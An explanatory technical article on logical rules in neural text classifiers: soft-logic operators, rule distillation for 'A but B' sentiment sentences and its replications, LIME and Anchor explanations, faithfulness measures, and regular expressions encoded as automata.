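# Logical Rules in Neural Text Classifiers: Methods, and Where They Make Decisions Easier to Understand

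## What rules are, and how a neural classifier can use them

Text classification assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam, or a positive or negative review. One way to do this is to write rules by hand. The textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of a rule that classifies a text as positive if it contains the word "love" without "don't" before it. Anyone can read such a rule and argue with it, but it breaks easily because language and circumstances change and words interact in more ways than a rule writer can foresee. Most classifiers therefore learn from examples that people have labelled. Neural networks do this very well, but they return a label and a probability without a reason.

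Researchers have tried to combine rules with neural networks since at least 1990, and since about 2016 they have done so with the deep networks now used for much of text classification. They hope to keep the accuracy of the network and the readability of the rules. How well a system does both depends largely on whether the rule a person reads also decides the label.

### From a text to a probability

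Logistic regression, the simplest relative of a neural classifier, adds up weighted evidence. Jurafsky and Martin work through a short film review with six features, given here with their illustrative weights in brackets: three positive words (2.5), two negative words (−5.0), the word "no" (−1.2), three pronouns such as "I" or "you" (0.5), no exclamation mark (2.0), and a log length of 4.19 (0.7). With a constant of 0.1, the weighted sum is 0.833. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts any number z into a value between 0 and 1. It converts 0.833 into 0.70, so the classifier gives the review a 70% probability of being positive. With more than two classes, a function called softmax turns one score per class into probabilities that add up to 1.

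The weights in this example can more or less be read as reasons: a negative word counts against the review twice as heavily as a positive word counts for it. A neural network stacks many such units in layers, each layer taking the previous one's outputs as its inputs, and learns its own features. Each word enters as an embedding, a long list of numbers, and the later layers multiply mixtures of mixtures of those numbers. A single unit may respond to several unrelated topics. DistilBERT, the fairly small network from which *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules, has about 66 million weights. Simpler models can also be hard to understand. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that nobody can follow a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if every weight is open to inspection.

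Networks of this size remain in use, although much larger language models can also classify text. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared DistilBERT and two similar networks, each trained further on labelled examples, with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On four standard datasets, the small networks matched or beat the language models at much lower cost and delay. Newer language models have since overtaken GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the accuracy comparison may have changed. A language model may also be unable to explain why it chose a class.

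### Atoms, rules and two kinds of logic

A rule states that a text belongs to a class if a condition holds. The condition is built from atoms, the smallest true-or-false tests in a rule, such as "the text contains *refund*". It can use three connectives: A AND B is true when both parts are true, A OR B when at least one is, and NOT A when A is false.

Many systems write their conditions in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an OR of ANDs. Here is a rule of that kind for finding complaints:

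> IF (the text contains "refund" AND NOT the text contains "thanks") OR (the text contains "broken" AND the text contains "again"), THEN complaint.

The sentence "The shop refuses to refund my broken kettle" contains "refund" and lacks "thanks", so the combination before the OR holds. The other combination fails because the sentence contains "broken" but lacks "again". Only one combination has to hold, so the rule labels the sentence a complaint. The rule also labels "Where can I read your refund policy?" a complaint, which is wrong, but a reader can see at once which atoms caused the error.

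First-order logic adds variables and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃), so that a rule can speak of some verb or some noun without naming it:

> ∀s: IF ∃v ∃n (v is a verb in s AND n is a noun in s AND v expresses refusal AND n names the seller AND n is the subject of v), THEN s is a complaint.

The condition holds for the sample sentence, where v can be "refuses" and n can be "shop". It also holds for "Your store declined to replace my phone", which contains none of the words in the DNF rule, but fails for "I refuse to buy anywhere else", where the subject of the verb is the customer. *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2022) names the lack of such variables as a limit of its system, SELOR. SELOR has to list "not great" and "no good" as separate rules, whereas a first-order rule could cover both by requiring a negation word together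 with a positive word.

The drawback is that something has to establish that "declined" expresses refusal, and if a neural network does this, the rule is readable but its atoms are not. Geng and colleagues' "first-order" rules begin with "for all x", but x stands for a whole text, so the rules do not refer to verbs or clauses within it. For most purposes they are DNF rules.

### Why ordinary logic blocks gradient descent

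Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. Gradient descent computes how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Ordinary logic provides no usable gradient. Suppose a network scores the atom "v expresses refusal" at 0.3, and the rule counts any score above 0.5 as true. The atom is false, and it would still be false at 0.45, so a small change in the score doesn't change the loss. The gradient is therefore zero, and the weights stay the same. At 0.5 the output jumps from false to true, so the gradient is undefined there.

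The usual remedy is soft logic, also known as fuzzy logic, which lets truth values take any value from 0 to 1 and replaces each connective with an arithmetic formula. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022) applies this to whole networks of logic gates. Three families of formulas are common. The table shows their results for A = 0.8 ("the verb expresses refusal") and B = 0.6 ("its subject is the seller"), following the formulas in *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks* (Medina Grespan, Gupta and Srikumar, 2021).

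| | Łukasiewicz | Product | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | max(A + B − 1, 0) = 0.4 | A × B = 0.48 | min(A, B) = 0.6 |
| A OR B | min(A + B, 1) = 1 | A + B − A × B = 0.92 | max(A, B) = 0.8 |
| NOT A | 1 − A = 0.2 | 1 − A = 0.2 | 1 − A = 0.2 |
| IF A THEN B | min(1 − A + B, 1) = 0.8 | B/A = 0.75 (1 if A ≤ B) | max(1 − A, B) = 0.6 |

When A and B are exactly 0 or 1, every formula gives the same result as ordinary logic. For values in between, the formulas differ considerably, especially in long rules. For example, the AND of five atoms that each score 0.8 is 0.8 under the minimum, 0.33 under the product and 0 under Łukasiewicz. The quantifier "for all" is a long AND, and "there exists" is a long OR. If three verbs in a sentence score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 for refusal, "there exists a verb that expresses refusal" scores 0.9 under the maximum and 0.93 under the product family.

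Some papers mix families, combining the product for AND with the maximum for OR. Each OR in the table comes from its AND through the law that "A or B" means the same as "not both not-A and not-B" (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020, *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*). For the product this gives 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92. The maximum gives 0.8 and, when paired with the product, breaks the law. This may be worthwhile, since in the same paper's experiments the largest gains came from combinations that break the usual logical laws. *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2016) uses a plain average as a second kind of AND, which gives 0.7 here. An average disagrees with ordinary logic even when every atom is fully true or fully false, because one true atom and one false one give 0.5 instead of 0.

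Training depends on the slope. At A = 0.8 and B = 0.6, the product passes a signal to each atom in proportion to the other's value. The minimum passes a signal only to B, the smaller. Łukasiewicz passes a full signal to both, but only while A + B exceeds 1. For a rule with n atoms, the sum has to exceed n − 1, as *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) notes, so ten atoms need an average above 0.9 before any learning starts. The product's signal can also become very weak, since with ten atoms at 0.5 each, the slope for any one of them is about 0.002.

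Medina Grespan and colleagues tested the families against each other. Łukasiewicz preserves logical laws best. For example, it always gives "A or not A" a value of 1, whereas the product family gives 0.84 when A = 0.8. But the product family did better in training. They taught networks to read handwritten digits from 1,000 labelled images and to add and multiply pairs of digits from rules alone. The product family in the table reached 88.0% on the arithmetic, and Łukasiewicz reached 75.9%. A variant that keeps the product for AND but computes IF A THEN B as 1 − A + A × B reached only 76.9%, which suggests that the choice of "if-then" matters at least as much as the choice of AND. The product family also did best at splitting sentences into phrases. Neither task is text classification, so the ranking is only a reasonable default.

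Another problem with the soft "if-then" is that a rule becomes truer when the truth value of its conclusion rises, but also when that of its condition falls. A network can thus satisfy "if refusal, then complaint" by no longer detecting refusals. Van Krieken and colleagues found that the common formulas split the training signal very unevenly between condition and conclusion.

Some systems avoid soft truth values when making a decision. The network in *Neurosymbolic Framework for Concept-Driven Logical Reasoning in Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition* (2026), which classifies human movements, computes its output with atoms and weights rounded to 0 or 1, but is trained with the slopes of a soft product version of the same rule. Rounding everything has limits in larger models. The language model in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) has product ANDs built into its layers,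 and its training became unstable once logical units made up much more than half of a layer.

### The parts a rule can play

The same complaint rule can enter a classifier in several places, and its effect on the label differs from one to the next.

A rule can serve as a training signal. Hu and colleagues used a rule about sentences of the form "A but B" in this way, training the network to imitate a version of itself that the rule had corrected. Afterwards the network can classify new texts without using the rule. Because the rule has influenced the weights but does not decide the label, a reader who knows the rule cannot be sure that the network follows it in a given case.

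A rule can also form part of the network's structure, with units that compute soft ANDs and ORs over atoms. Some networks of this type learn a DNF rule from data. The printed rule is exactly what the network computes if the network rounds its atoms and weights to 0 or 1 when it classifies and no other path leads to the output. If the network keeps soft values, the printed rule only approximates the computation.

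When the rule is itself the classifier, the rule alone determines the label. For example, a program might check whether a text contains "refund" and lacks "thanks", and use the answer as the label. The rule works the same way whether a person wrote it, an algorithm found it or a language model proposed it.

SELOR, a system by Lee and colleagues, produces a reason for each text it classifies. Given a review, a neural network selects a condition that the review satisfies, such as "awesome" occurring at least twice. A separate component estimates how often texts that meet this condition are positive, say 90% of the time, and the system predicts the label from that estimate alone. The rule therefore determines the label, but the reader does not learn why the network chose that rule over others that the review also satisfies.

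A rule can act as a policy layer that turns neural scores into a decision. For example, one network might score a message for anger and another for whether it concerns a payment, and a written rule sends the message to a complaints team if both scores exceed 0.8. The rule does not correct errors in the scores or explain why the anger score was 0.83.

Finally, a rule can be a description extracted from a trained network. Geng and colleagues extracted rules from a network that classifies emotions in tweets. The rules were 80.58% accurate, compared with 80.59% for the network. As long as the network stays in use, it makes the decisions and the rules describe how it makes them. An operator could also replace the network with the rules, which would then be the classifier.

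### Measuring the classifier and measuring the explanation

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 messages are complaints, and that a classifier flags 80 messages, of which 60 are complaints. It has 60 true positives, 20 false positives, 40 false negatives and 880 true negatives. *Text Classification* (Minneker, 2026) gives the standard definition of accuracy as the share of all decisions that are correct, which here is (60 + 880)/1,000, or 94%. A classifier that never flags anything would score 90%, so 94% is less impressive than it sounds. Precision and recall measure only how well the classifier identifies complaints. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are complaints, 60/80 or 75%, and recall is the share of complaints that the classifier flags, 60/100 or 60%.

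Lowering the probability threshold at which the classifier flags a message usually raises recall and lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes this tradeoff across all thresholds in one number. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of complaints, here 0.1. Lee and colleagues use this measure because it suits datasets with one rare class better than the more familiar area under the ROC curve.

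Coverage is the share of texts that meet a rule's condition. It is often tiny. For example, the rule "awesome AND tasty, therefore positive" applies to 0.37% of the restaurant and business reviews in one dataset.

Fidelity is the share of a classifier's decisions that a set of rules reproduces, whether or not those decisions are right. Imagine a classifier that has learned to call nearly every message with the word "refund" a complaint, and that gets 60 of 100 messages right. The rule "contains *refund*, therefore complaint; otherwise not" reproduces 98 of its 100 decisions, so the rule's fidelity is 98%, but its accuracy is at most 62%. The rule is useful for finding out what is wrong with the classifier, but it would sort messages poorly. The matching accuracies in the tweet experiment do not by themselves establish high fidelity, because two classifiers that are each right 80.6% of the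 time could still disagree on almost 39% of texts if they err on different ones.

A rule with perfect fidelity may still not reflect how the network makes its decisions. If messages about refunds nearly always mention an order number too, a rule about "refund" may reproduce the decisions of a network that responds to order numbers. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the decision. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who knew how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, and that models designed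 to be interpretable should face the same tests as other models.

Lee and colleagues use "human precision" to mean how often people judge a stated reason to be a sensible ground for the prediction. For example, containing the word "awesome" twice is a sensible ground for labelling a text positive, but containing the word "is" is not, though both reasons are equally easy to read. Human precision therefore measures plausibility, and an unfaithful explanation can still score high. In the work on Anchor, the same phrase means the share of people's confident guesses about a model's behaviour that turn out right.

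### LIME and Anchor

Researchers who propose a new way to explain a classifier usually compare it with two post-hoc methods, which explain a trained classifier from its outputs without changing it. Neither method needs access to the weights or affects the predicted label.

LIME (Ribeiro et al., 2016) approximates a classifier near one input with a weighted sum of words. It makes many copies of the text with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each copy to get a probability, f. It then fits a weighted sum of word indicators, g, by minimising the sum of π × (f − g)² over the copies. The factor π is larger for copies that resemble the original, so the fit is closest near the original text. A cap on the number of words keeps the result short. One test applied LIME to a classifier that told newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The highest weights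 went to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's reliance on header words was not apparent from its accuracy on held-out posts from the same collection.

LIME's weights apply only to texts similar to the one being explained, and LIME does not show how similar they must be. For example, "not" gets a positive weight in "This movie is not bad", but a reader would be wrong to expect the same in "not good".

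*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposes a method called Anchor, partly to deal with that problem. Anchor returns a local if-then rule. For the same sentence, the rule is that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the classifier will predict positive. To test a candidate rule, the method keeps the words in the rule, replaces others with random words of the same part of speech, and counts how often the classifier still gives the original label. The rule qualifies as an anchor if this share is at least 95%, to a set level of statistical confidence. The search starts from an empty rule and adds one word at a time, keeping the ten best candidates at each step. Among the rules that qualify, it prefers the one with the largest coverage, which is the share of altered texts that meet the rule's condition. This share may differ from the share of real texts that meet it.

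An anchor makes clear when it applies, but it can be too narrow to be very useful. When a small change to the input would flip the label, the rule has to include nearly everything in the input; one anchor for a prediction of a person's income needed nine conditions. An anchor also describes only how the classifier behaves on altered texts and doesn't show what happens inside it. The explanations in the 2018 paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes to compute, but Lee and colleagues measured about 48 minutes for one review with BERT as the classifier, compared with 55 seconds for LIME.

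## Teaching a sentiment classifier one rule about "but"

"The plot is thin, but the acting is wonderful" reads as praise. With the clauses swapped, it reads as a complaint, because the clause after "but" determines the overall sentiment. In 2016, Hu and colleagues turned this pattern into a single rule and used it to train a sentiment classifier, which labels sentences as positive or negative. Their method is probably the best-known way to put a written rule into an ordinary neural network, and several groups have since retested it with the same rule.

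The network they started from is poorly suited to such sentences. It is a convolutional network (CNN), which slides a set of filters over windows of a few words. Each filter responds to certain kinds of phrase, and the network keeps only each filter's highest response in the sentence. A filter that responds to "acting is wonderful" therefore gives much the same value whether the phrase comes before or after "but". Only windows that include "but" carry information about which clause came last.

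### From the rule to a corrected prediction

For a sentence of the form "A but B", the rule is that the whole sentence is positive if and only if B is positive. The method runs the network on B alone and uses the resulting probability, b, as the truth value of "B is positive".

The method then uses soft logic to calculate how well each possible label for the sentence would satisfy the rule. It joins the two halves of the rule with the averaging AND. If the label is positive, "if the sentence is positive, then B is positive" has the value b and the converse has the value 1, so the rule's truth value r is (1 + b)/2. If the label is negative, the two halves have the values 1 and 1 − b, so r is (2 − b)/2. A sentence without "but" satisfies the rule whatever its label, so r is 1 for both labels.

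Next comes the correction. The network has given the sentence x a probability p for each label y, and the method looks for new probabilities q that fit the rule better without moving far from p. It measures the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. For one rule, q minimises

> KL(q‖p) + Cλ(1 − E[r])

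where E[r] is the truth value of the rule averaged over the labels with the weights q. The number λ expresses confidence in this particular rule, and C sets how much violations count in general. Setting the derivative to zero, with the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, gives a formula that needs no search:

> q(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) exp(−Cλ(1 − r(x,y)))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one computes the right-hand side for each label and rescales the results to add up to 1. *Learning from Noisy Crowd Labels with Logics* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) contains the full derivation. Hu and colleagues call the step a projection. It adapts posterior regularization, an older technique that constrains a model's output probabilities instead of its weights.

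Suppose that the network gives a sentence a 60% probability of being positive, but gives clause B only 10%. The truth values are then 0.55 for the positive label and 0.95 for the negative one. With C = 6 and λ = 1, the values that Hu and colleagues used:

> positive: 0.6 × exp(−6 × 0.45) = 0.6 × 0.067 = 0.040
>
> negative: 0.4 × exp(−6 × 0.05) = 0.4 × 0.741 = 0.296

Rescaled, the positive probability is 0.040/(0.040 + 0.296), or about 0.12. The label changes from positive to negative.

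The formula also shows how much the rule can change a prediction. Dividing one line by the other shows that the rule multiplies the odds of "positive" by exp(6 × (b − 0.5)). This factor is 1 when the network is undecided about clause B, and it always stays between about 1/20 and 20. If the network is more than about 95% sure that the whole sentence is positive, then even a clause B that it considers certainly negative will not change the label. Hu and colleagues mention a sharper variant in a footnote, in which the truth values are b and 1 − b. In the example, this variant would lower the positive probability to about 0.01. *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification* (Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer, 2018) describes the rule in this sharper form.

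### The teacher and the student

Hu and colleagues did not want to depend on the rule every time the classifier is used. They call the corrected probabilities q the teacher and the network itself the student, and they train the student to imitate the teacher as well as to predict the true labels. For each training sentence the loss is

> (1 − π) × ℓ(true label, p) + π × ℓ(q, p)

where ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is large when p gives a low probability to whatever the target favours. Training a network on the outputs of another model in this way is known as distillation. Normally the teacher is a finished model. Here there is only one set of weights, and the method recomputes the teacher from the current student at every step.

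Early in training, the student is not yet accurate enough to produce a good teacher, so the imitation weight π starts low. After t passes through the training data, π is 1 − 0.95^t, which is 5% after the first pass and about 40% after the tenth.

After training, one can classify a new sentence with the student alone, which doesn't use the rule, or apply the projection once more to the student's output. Hu and colleagues found the projected version more accurate, but they recommend the student alone where checking the rule would be slow or impossible.

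### The gains reported in 2016

The main test used SST2, a two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. It has 6,920 film-review sentences for training and 1,821 for testing, plus labels for tens of thousands of shorter phrases within the training sentences. The plain CNN was 87.2% accurate. The distilled student reached 88.8%, and the final projection raised this to 89.3%. With both steps, the gains were smaller on two other datasets, from 81.3% to 81.7% on a second set of film reviews and from 84.3% to 85.3% on customer reviews of products.

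Hu and colleagues also tried simpler ways of using the rule on SST2. Giving the network only the clause after "but" hardly helped (87.3%). Training the network normally and adding the projection afterwards gave 87.9%. On these figures, distillation contributed more than projection, gaining 1.6 points by itself compared with 0.7. This mattered for the paper's larger claim that the procedure moves the rule's knowledge into the network's weights.

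Another result in the same paper fits this claim less well. Hu and colleagues also used the method to find names in news text, where a network labels each word as, for example, the beginning or inside of a person's or organisation's name. The rules forbid impossible sequences, such as the inside of an organisation's name directly after the beginning of a person's. On a score that combines precision and recall, the plain network reached 89.55, the distilled student 89.80 and the projected version 91.11, so most of the gain came from applying the rules at the end. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the type of rule, which links neighbouring labels and so requires the model to choose them together.

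### One hundred random seeds

Two training runs of the same network rarely produce the same classifier. A random seed determines the starting weights, among other things, and can noticeably change the result on a small dataset. Krishna and colleagues trained the plain CNN on the SST2 sentences with 100 different seeds and got accuracies from 83.47% to 87.20%. That spread is more than twice the gain that the 2016 paper attributes to distillation.

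They then ran the code that Hu and colleagues had published, with the same settings and 100 seeds for each version of the method. The table shows the original figures beside the averages. The last two columns cover only the test sentences of the form "A but B", about 210 of the 1,821. The networks in the last column were trained on whole sentences, without the labels for shorter phrases.

| Version | SST2, reported in 2016 | SST2, average of 100 seeds | "But" sentences, average | "But" sentences, no phrase labels |
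|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CNN | 87.2 | 87.66 | 80.25 | 78.69 |
| Distillation only | 88.8 | 87.97 | 82.17 | 79.04 |
| Projection only | 87.9 | 88.73 | 89.56 | 83.40 |
| Both | 89.3 | 88.77 | 89.13 | 83.32 |

In the averages, the order of importance is reversed, and projection matters more than distillation. Projection alone gains about 1.1 points overall and 9.3 points on "but" sentences. Both figures represent the same gain of between 19 and 20 sentences (1.07% of all 1,821 and 9.3% of the 210 with "but"), because projection doesn't change the predictions for sentences without "but". Distillation alone gains 0.3 points overall and adds nothing useful to projection. On "but" sentences, the combination does slightly worse than projection alone. In the experiments without phrase labels, Krishna and colleagues found a statistically significant effect for projection but not for distillation.

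They attribute the discrepancy to chance, saying that a small dataset and few runs made distillation look better than it is. That seems to me to explain the numbers, but it doesn't explain why distillation has so little effect.

 The two formulas suggest an answer.

### Why projection helps and distillation hardly does

In the worked example, the network gives p = 0.6 for "positive" and the teacher gives 0.12. Here we also assume that π has reached 0.4. Because the cross-entropy is linear in its target, the two parts of the loss are equivalent to a single loss with a blended target. Chen and colleagues use this simplification in their own version of the method. Training pushes the network's score with a strength equal to the difference between p and the blended target.

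If the true label is negative, the blended target for "positive" is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.048. The push is then 0.55, compared with 0.6 from the label alone. The teacher pushes in the same direction as the label, so the student learns nothing new from it. If the true label is positive, making the sentence an exception to the rule, the blended target is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.648. The push in the positive direction shrinks from 0.4 to about 0.05. On labeled "but" sentences, distillation therefore mostly weakens the training signal from exceptions. On all other sentences, the teacher's prediction is identical to the student's, so imitating it has no effect.

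Projection instead adds new information when the network makes its decision, by running the network a second time on clause B alone. A short clause is easier for the CNN to classify than a sentence with two opposed halves. Phrase labels probably make this second prediction more reliable, which would explain why projection gains 9.3 points with them and only 4.7 without.

Krishna and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between each network's predictions on "but" sentences and the same predictions after projection corrected them toward the rule. The divergence would be small if a network had already learned the rule. It averaged 0.27 for the plain CNN and 0.26 for the distilled one, so distillation had brought the network barely closer to the rule.

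If distillation mainly mutes labels that conflict with the rule, it should be more useful when many labels are wrong. An experiment by Chen and colleagues tests this. They trained the same type of CNN on 4,999 film-review sentences labeled by 203 crowd workers of uneven reliability, and averaged the results over 50 runs. AggNet, which estimates each worker's reliability but uses no rule, reached 78.47% accuracy. Their distilled student reached 78.85%, a small but statistically significant gain, and a final projection raised this to 79.22%. Training on the correct labels gave 79.26%. The rule therefore closed most of the gap between AggNet and training on correct labels, and about half of that improvement came from distillation.

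### Better word embeddings, and sentences people agree on

The CNN in these experiments starts from word2vec, which gives each word the same initial embedding in every sentence. Krishna and colleagues replaced word2vec with ELMo, a language model that computes each word's embedding from the sentence around it. They added no rule and used only sentence labels. Accuracy on "but" sentences rose from 78.69% to 86.51%, above the 83.40% achieved by projection with word2vec. Overall accuracy rose by 2.9 points, or about 53 test sentences, and about 32 of these contained "but" or a negation.

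Projecting the ELMo network's output raised its accuracy on "but" sentences only to 87.20%, and the effect was not statistically significant. Projection had less to correct because the network's average KL divergence from the rule was 0.13, half that of the CNN. After training, the embeddings of words within clause A resembled each other, as did those within clause B, while word2vec embeddings did not show this pattern. The network had evidently learned from examples that "but" divides a sentence, though similar embeddings do not prove that it bases its decision on clause B.

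The accuracy figures so far treat the dataset's labels as correct, which is doubtful for "but" sentences. Krishna and colleagues asked nine people to score each test sentence containing "but" or a negation as negative (0), neutral (0.5) or positive (1). "The fight scenes are fun, but it grows tedious" got seven neutral votes and averaged exactly 0.5. In a few cases the average contradicted the dataset's label. One sentence praises two actors but then complains that the story sabotages their screen time. SST2 labels it positive, but it averaged 0.28, which agrees with the rule. Another sentence labeled positive calls a film slight and tossed off, but says it should go down well enough with popcorn. It averaged 0.22, which agrees with clause A instead.

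Krishna and colleagues then gradually removed the ambiguous sentences. They kept only sentences with an average score above a rising threshold, or equally far towards the negative end, and measured accuracy on those. As the threshold rose, the benefit of projection shrank. Beyond 0.85, where at most one of the nine people can have disagreed outright, projection lowered average accuracy. This is probably because sentences on which nearly everyone agrees contain plenty of evidence in both halves. The network already classifies them well, so a correction based on clause B alone is more likely to introduce errors than to fix them. ELMo kept its advantage at every threshold.

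### Where the rule itself is wrong

A cruder way to apply the rule is to delete clause A. In *Feature Extraction Functions for Neural Logic Rule Learning*, Gupta, Robles-Kelly and Bouadjenek (2020) did this to "but" sentences before feeding them to the CNN. On the 210 "but" sentences in SST2, this gave 88.7%, compared with 79.0% for the plain CNN and 82.9% for the distilled one. On customer reviews, following the rule more strictly gave worse results: 73.1% for the plain CNN, 72.4% with distillation and 69.2% with clause B only. There were only 413 such sentences and the error margins overlap, so the loss is uncertain.

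The rule can fail because "but" does not always mark a change of sentiment. Gupta, Robles-Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *MARKS-mech*, give the example "John is good at math but he is best in Physics". Both clauses are favourable, so deleting the first discards evidence. A product review may also describe a serious fault before "but" and a small consolation after it, in which case the first clause reflects the writer's overall verdict.

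### Tests on transformers

Transformers such as BERT have since replaced ELMo. In these models, each word's embedding depends on all the other words in the sentence. *PERCY* (Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly, 2023) reports the largest direct test of Hu and colleagues' method on such embeddings. The test covered 40 classifiers, combining two network types with five kinds of embedding, with and without further training of the embeddings, and with and without distillation. The test sentences contained "but", "yet", "though" or "while".

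Distillation again made little difference in most pairs. With BERT embeddings and a CNN, accuracy on SST2 was 98.33% both with and without it when the embeddings were trained further, and 82.42% against 82.58% when they were not. The 98.33% figure is suspiciously high for difficult sentences, since *SentiBERT* (2020), which proposes a version of BERT that follows grammatical structure, reports 92.39% for BERT on SST2 sentences of all kinds. The differences between paired classifiers are more informative than the accuracy figures themselves.

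*PERCY* also tests whether the classifiers reach the right label for the right reason. Its score counts a sentence only if the label is correct and the words of the clause favoured by the rule contributed significantly more to the prediction than those of the other clause, as measured by LIME or one of two similar methods. No classifier scored above 25% on SST2. For the best BERT classifier, distillation raised the LIME-based score only from 22.7% to 23.4%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the methods largely fail to make networks decide by the correct clause. However, the score is harsh because a clause has only a handful of words, so even a real difference may not reach statistical significance. The test also includes sentences whose two halves agree, where using both is sensible.

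*Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about a BERT classifier that was not taught the rule. The method splits a prediction into contributions from combinations of words, then searches for the logical formula that best matches them. For "Strange it is, but delightfully so", the best formula was that "delightfully" is present and "strange it is" is absent. Over 36 such sentences, 83.9% of the best formulas included the presence of words from the clause after "but", and 93.5% included the absence of words from the clause before it. The study then gave BERT only the clause after "but" from 410 sentences. Accuracy was 84.39%, compared with 84.63% for the full sentences, a difference of one sentence.

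This is good evidence that BERT usually does not need clause A, although the same accuracy can come from different decisions on individual sentences. The search also focused on sentences where clause B has the same sentiment as the whole sentence and clause A has the opposite sentiment, so it provides little evidence about what BERT does when the rule gives the wrong answer.

*The Inner Sentiments of a Thought* (2023) tracked a model's sentiment prediction word by word through a sentence, and found that it often shifted towards the opposite sentiment at the word "but", before clause B had begun. *SentiBERT* used a stricter test, in which a model had to label clause A, clause B and the combined phrase correctly as positive, negative or neutral. A standard BERT classifier got all three right in only 26.1% of cases with opposed clauses, and *SentiBERT* in 30.7%. Models of this type have clearly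 learned something about "but" from data, but they can classify the whole sentence correctly while misclassifying its parts. The projection depends on the classification of clause B, so errors there would carry over to its output.

### What a person can inspect

Even if distillation had worked as intended, the student would be no easier to inspect than the plain CNN, since none of its weights corresponds to the rule. Checking whether it follows the rule would mean running it on many "but" sentences and comparing its labels for the whole sentences with its labels for clause B. The rule also can't simply be removed from the trained network. Gupta and colleagues point out that changing a distilled rule means retraining the network, which is awkward if the rule turns out not to suit customer reviews.

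The final projection lets a reader see how the rule changed a prediction. In the worked example, the network gave the sentence 0.6 and clause B 0.1, and the rule lowered the result to 0.12, which changed the label. If the label is wrong, the reader can tell whether the network misjudged clause B or the sentence is an exception to the rule. An operator can weaken the rule by lowering C, or switch it off, without retraining. However, the projection doesn't explain why the network gave 0.6 or 0.1, and it provides no information about the nearly nine in ten SST2 sentences without "but".

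In *A Mask-based Logic Rules Dissemination Method for Sentiment Classifiers*, Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly (2023) made the choice of clause visible in another way. They trained a network to predict a mask, a 0 or 1 for each word, and multiplied the word embeddings by it before classification. The mask should remove clause A and "but" from a sentence with opposed clauses, and keep every word of any other sentence. On tweets about Covid-19, the mask method did better than distillation or ELMo embeddings on a version of the *PERCY* score. The comparison somewhat favours the mask, because the score rewards reliance on the clause that the mask selects, and because Gupta and colleagues had left out tweets that broke the rule when they built the dataset. They tested only recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word, and no transformers.

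The mask often removed clause A even when the two clauses agreed, so *MARKS-mech* adds a second network that estimates the probability c that they conflict. A word with mask value m then enters the classifier with weight 1 − c + c × m. Because these values are probabilities rather than strict zeros and ones, the problem of soft values returns. With c = 0.8 and m = 0.1, a word in clause A keeps 28% of its strength, so a clause that the mask appears to have removed can still affect the label.

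## Building regular expressions and logical constraints into a network

After distillation, no part of the trained network corresponds to the rule. A more direct approach is to build the rule into the network, so that particular weights or units compute it. Researchers have done this with regular expressions, which companies have long used to sort customer messages, and with logical constraints on the steps between a text and its label. They mostly intended these methods for tasks with few labelled examples, since a written rule can work without any.

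### A pattern as a machine with three states

A regular expression is a pattern that a text either matches or doesn't. This one describes refund requests:

`ANY* (want | need) ANY* refund ANY*`

ANY stands for any single word, the asterisk lets it occur zero or more times, and the bar means "or". A text matches if "want" or "need" comes somewhere before "refund". "I want a refund" matches, but "Is the refund what you want?" doesn't. The pattern wrongly accepts "I don't want a refund" and misses "Please return my money".

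A standard algorithm converts any regular expression into a finite automaton, a machine that reads a text one word at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. The automaton for this pattern needs three states and starts in state 0. It can move to state 1 when it reads "want" or "need", and then to state 2, the accepting state, when it reads "refund". The three ANYs also let it stay in its current state whatever the word is. The text matches if at least one route through the states ends in state 2.

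The same process works as arithmetic. A state vector of three numbers records how many routes lead to each state so far. Each word has a 3 × 3 matrix, with a 1 in a given row and column if the word can take the automaton from the row's state to the column's state:

```
other words     want, need      refund
1 0 0           1 1 0           1 0 0
0 1 0           0 1 0           0 1 1
0 0 1           0 0 1           0 0 1
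```

Reading a word means multiplying the state vector by that word's matrix. For "I want a refund", this gives:

| Word read | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| I | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| want | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| refund | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last number is 1, so the text matches. "I want, really want, a refund" would end with 2, because either "want" can take the automaton to state 1.

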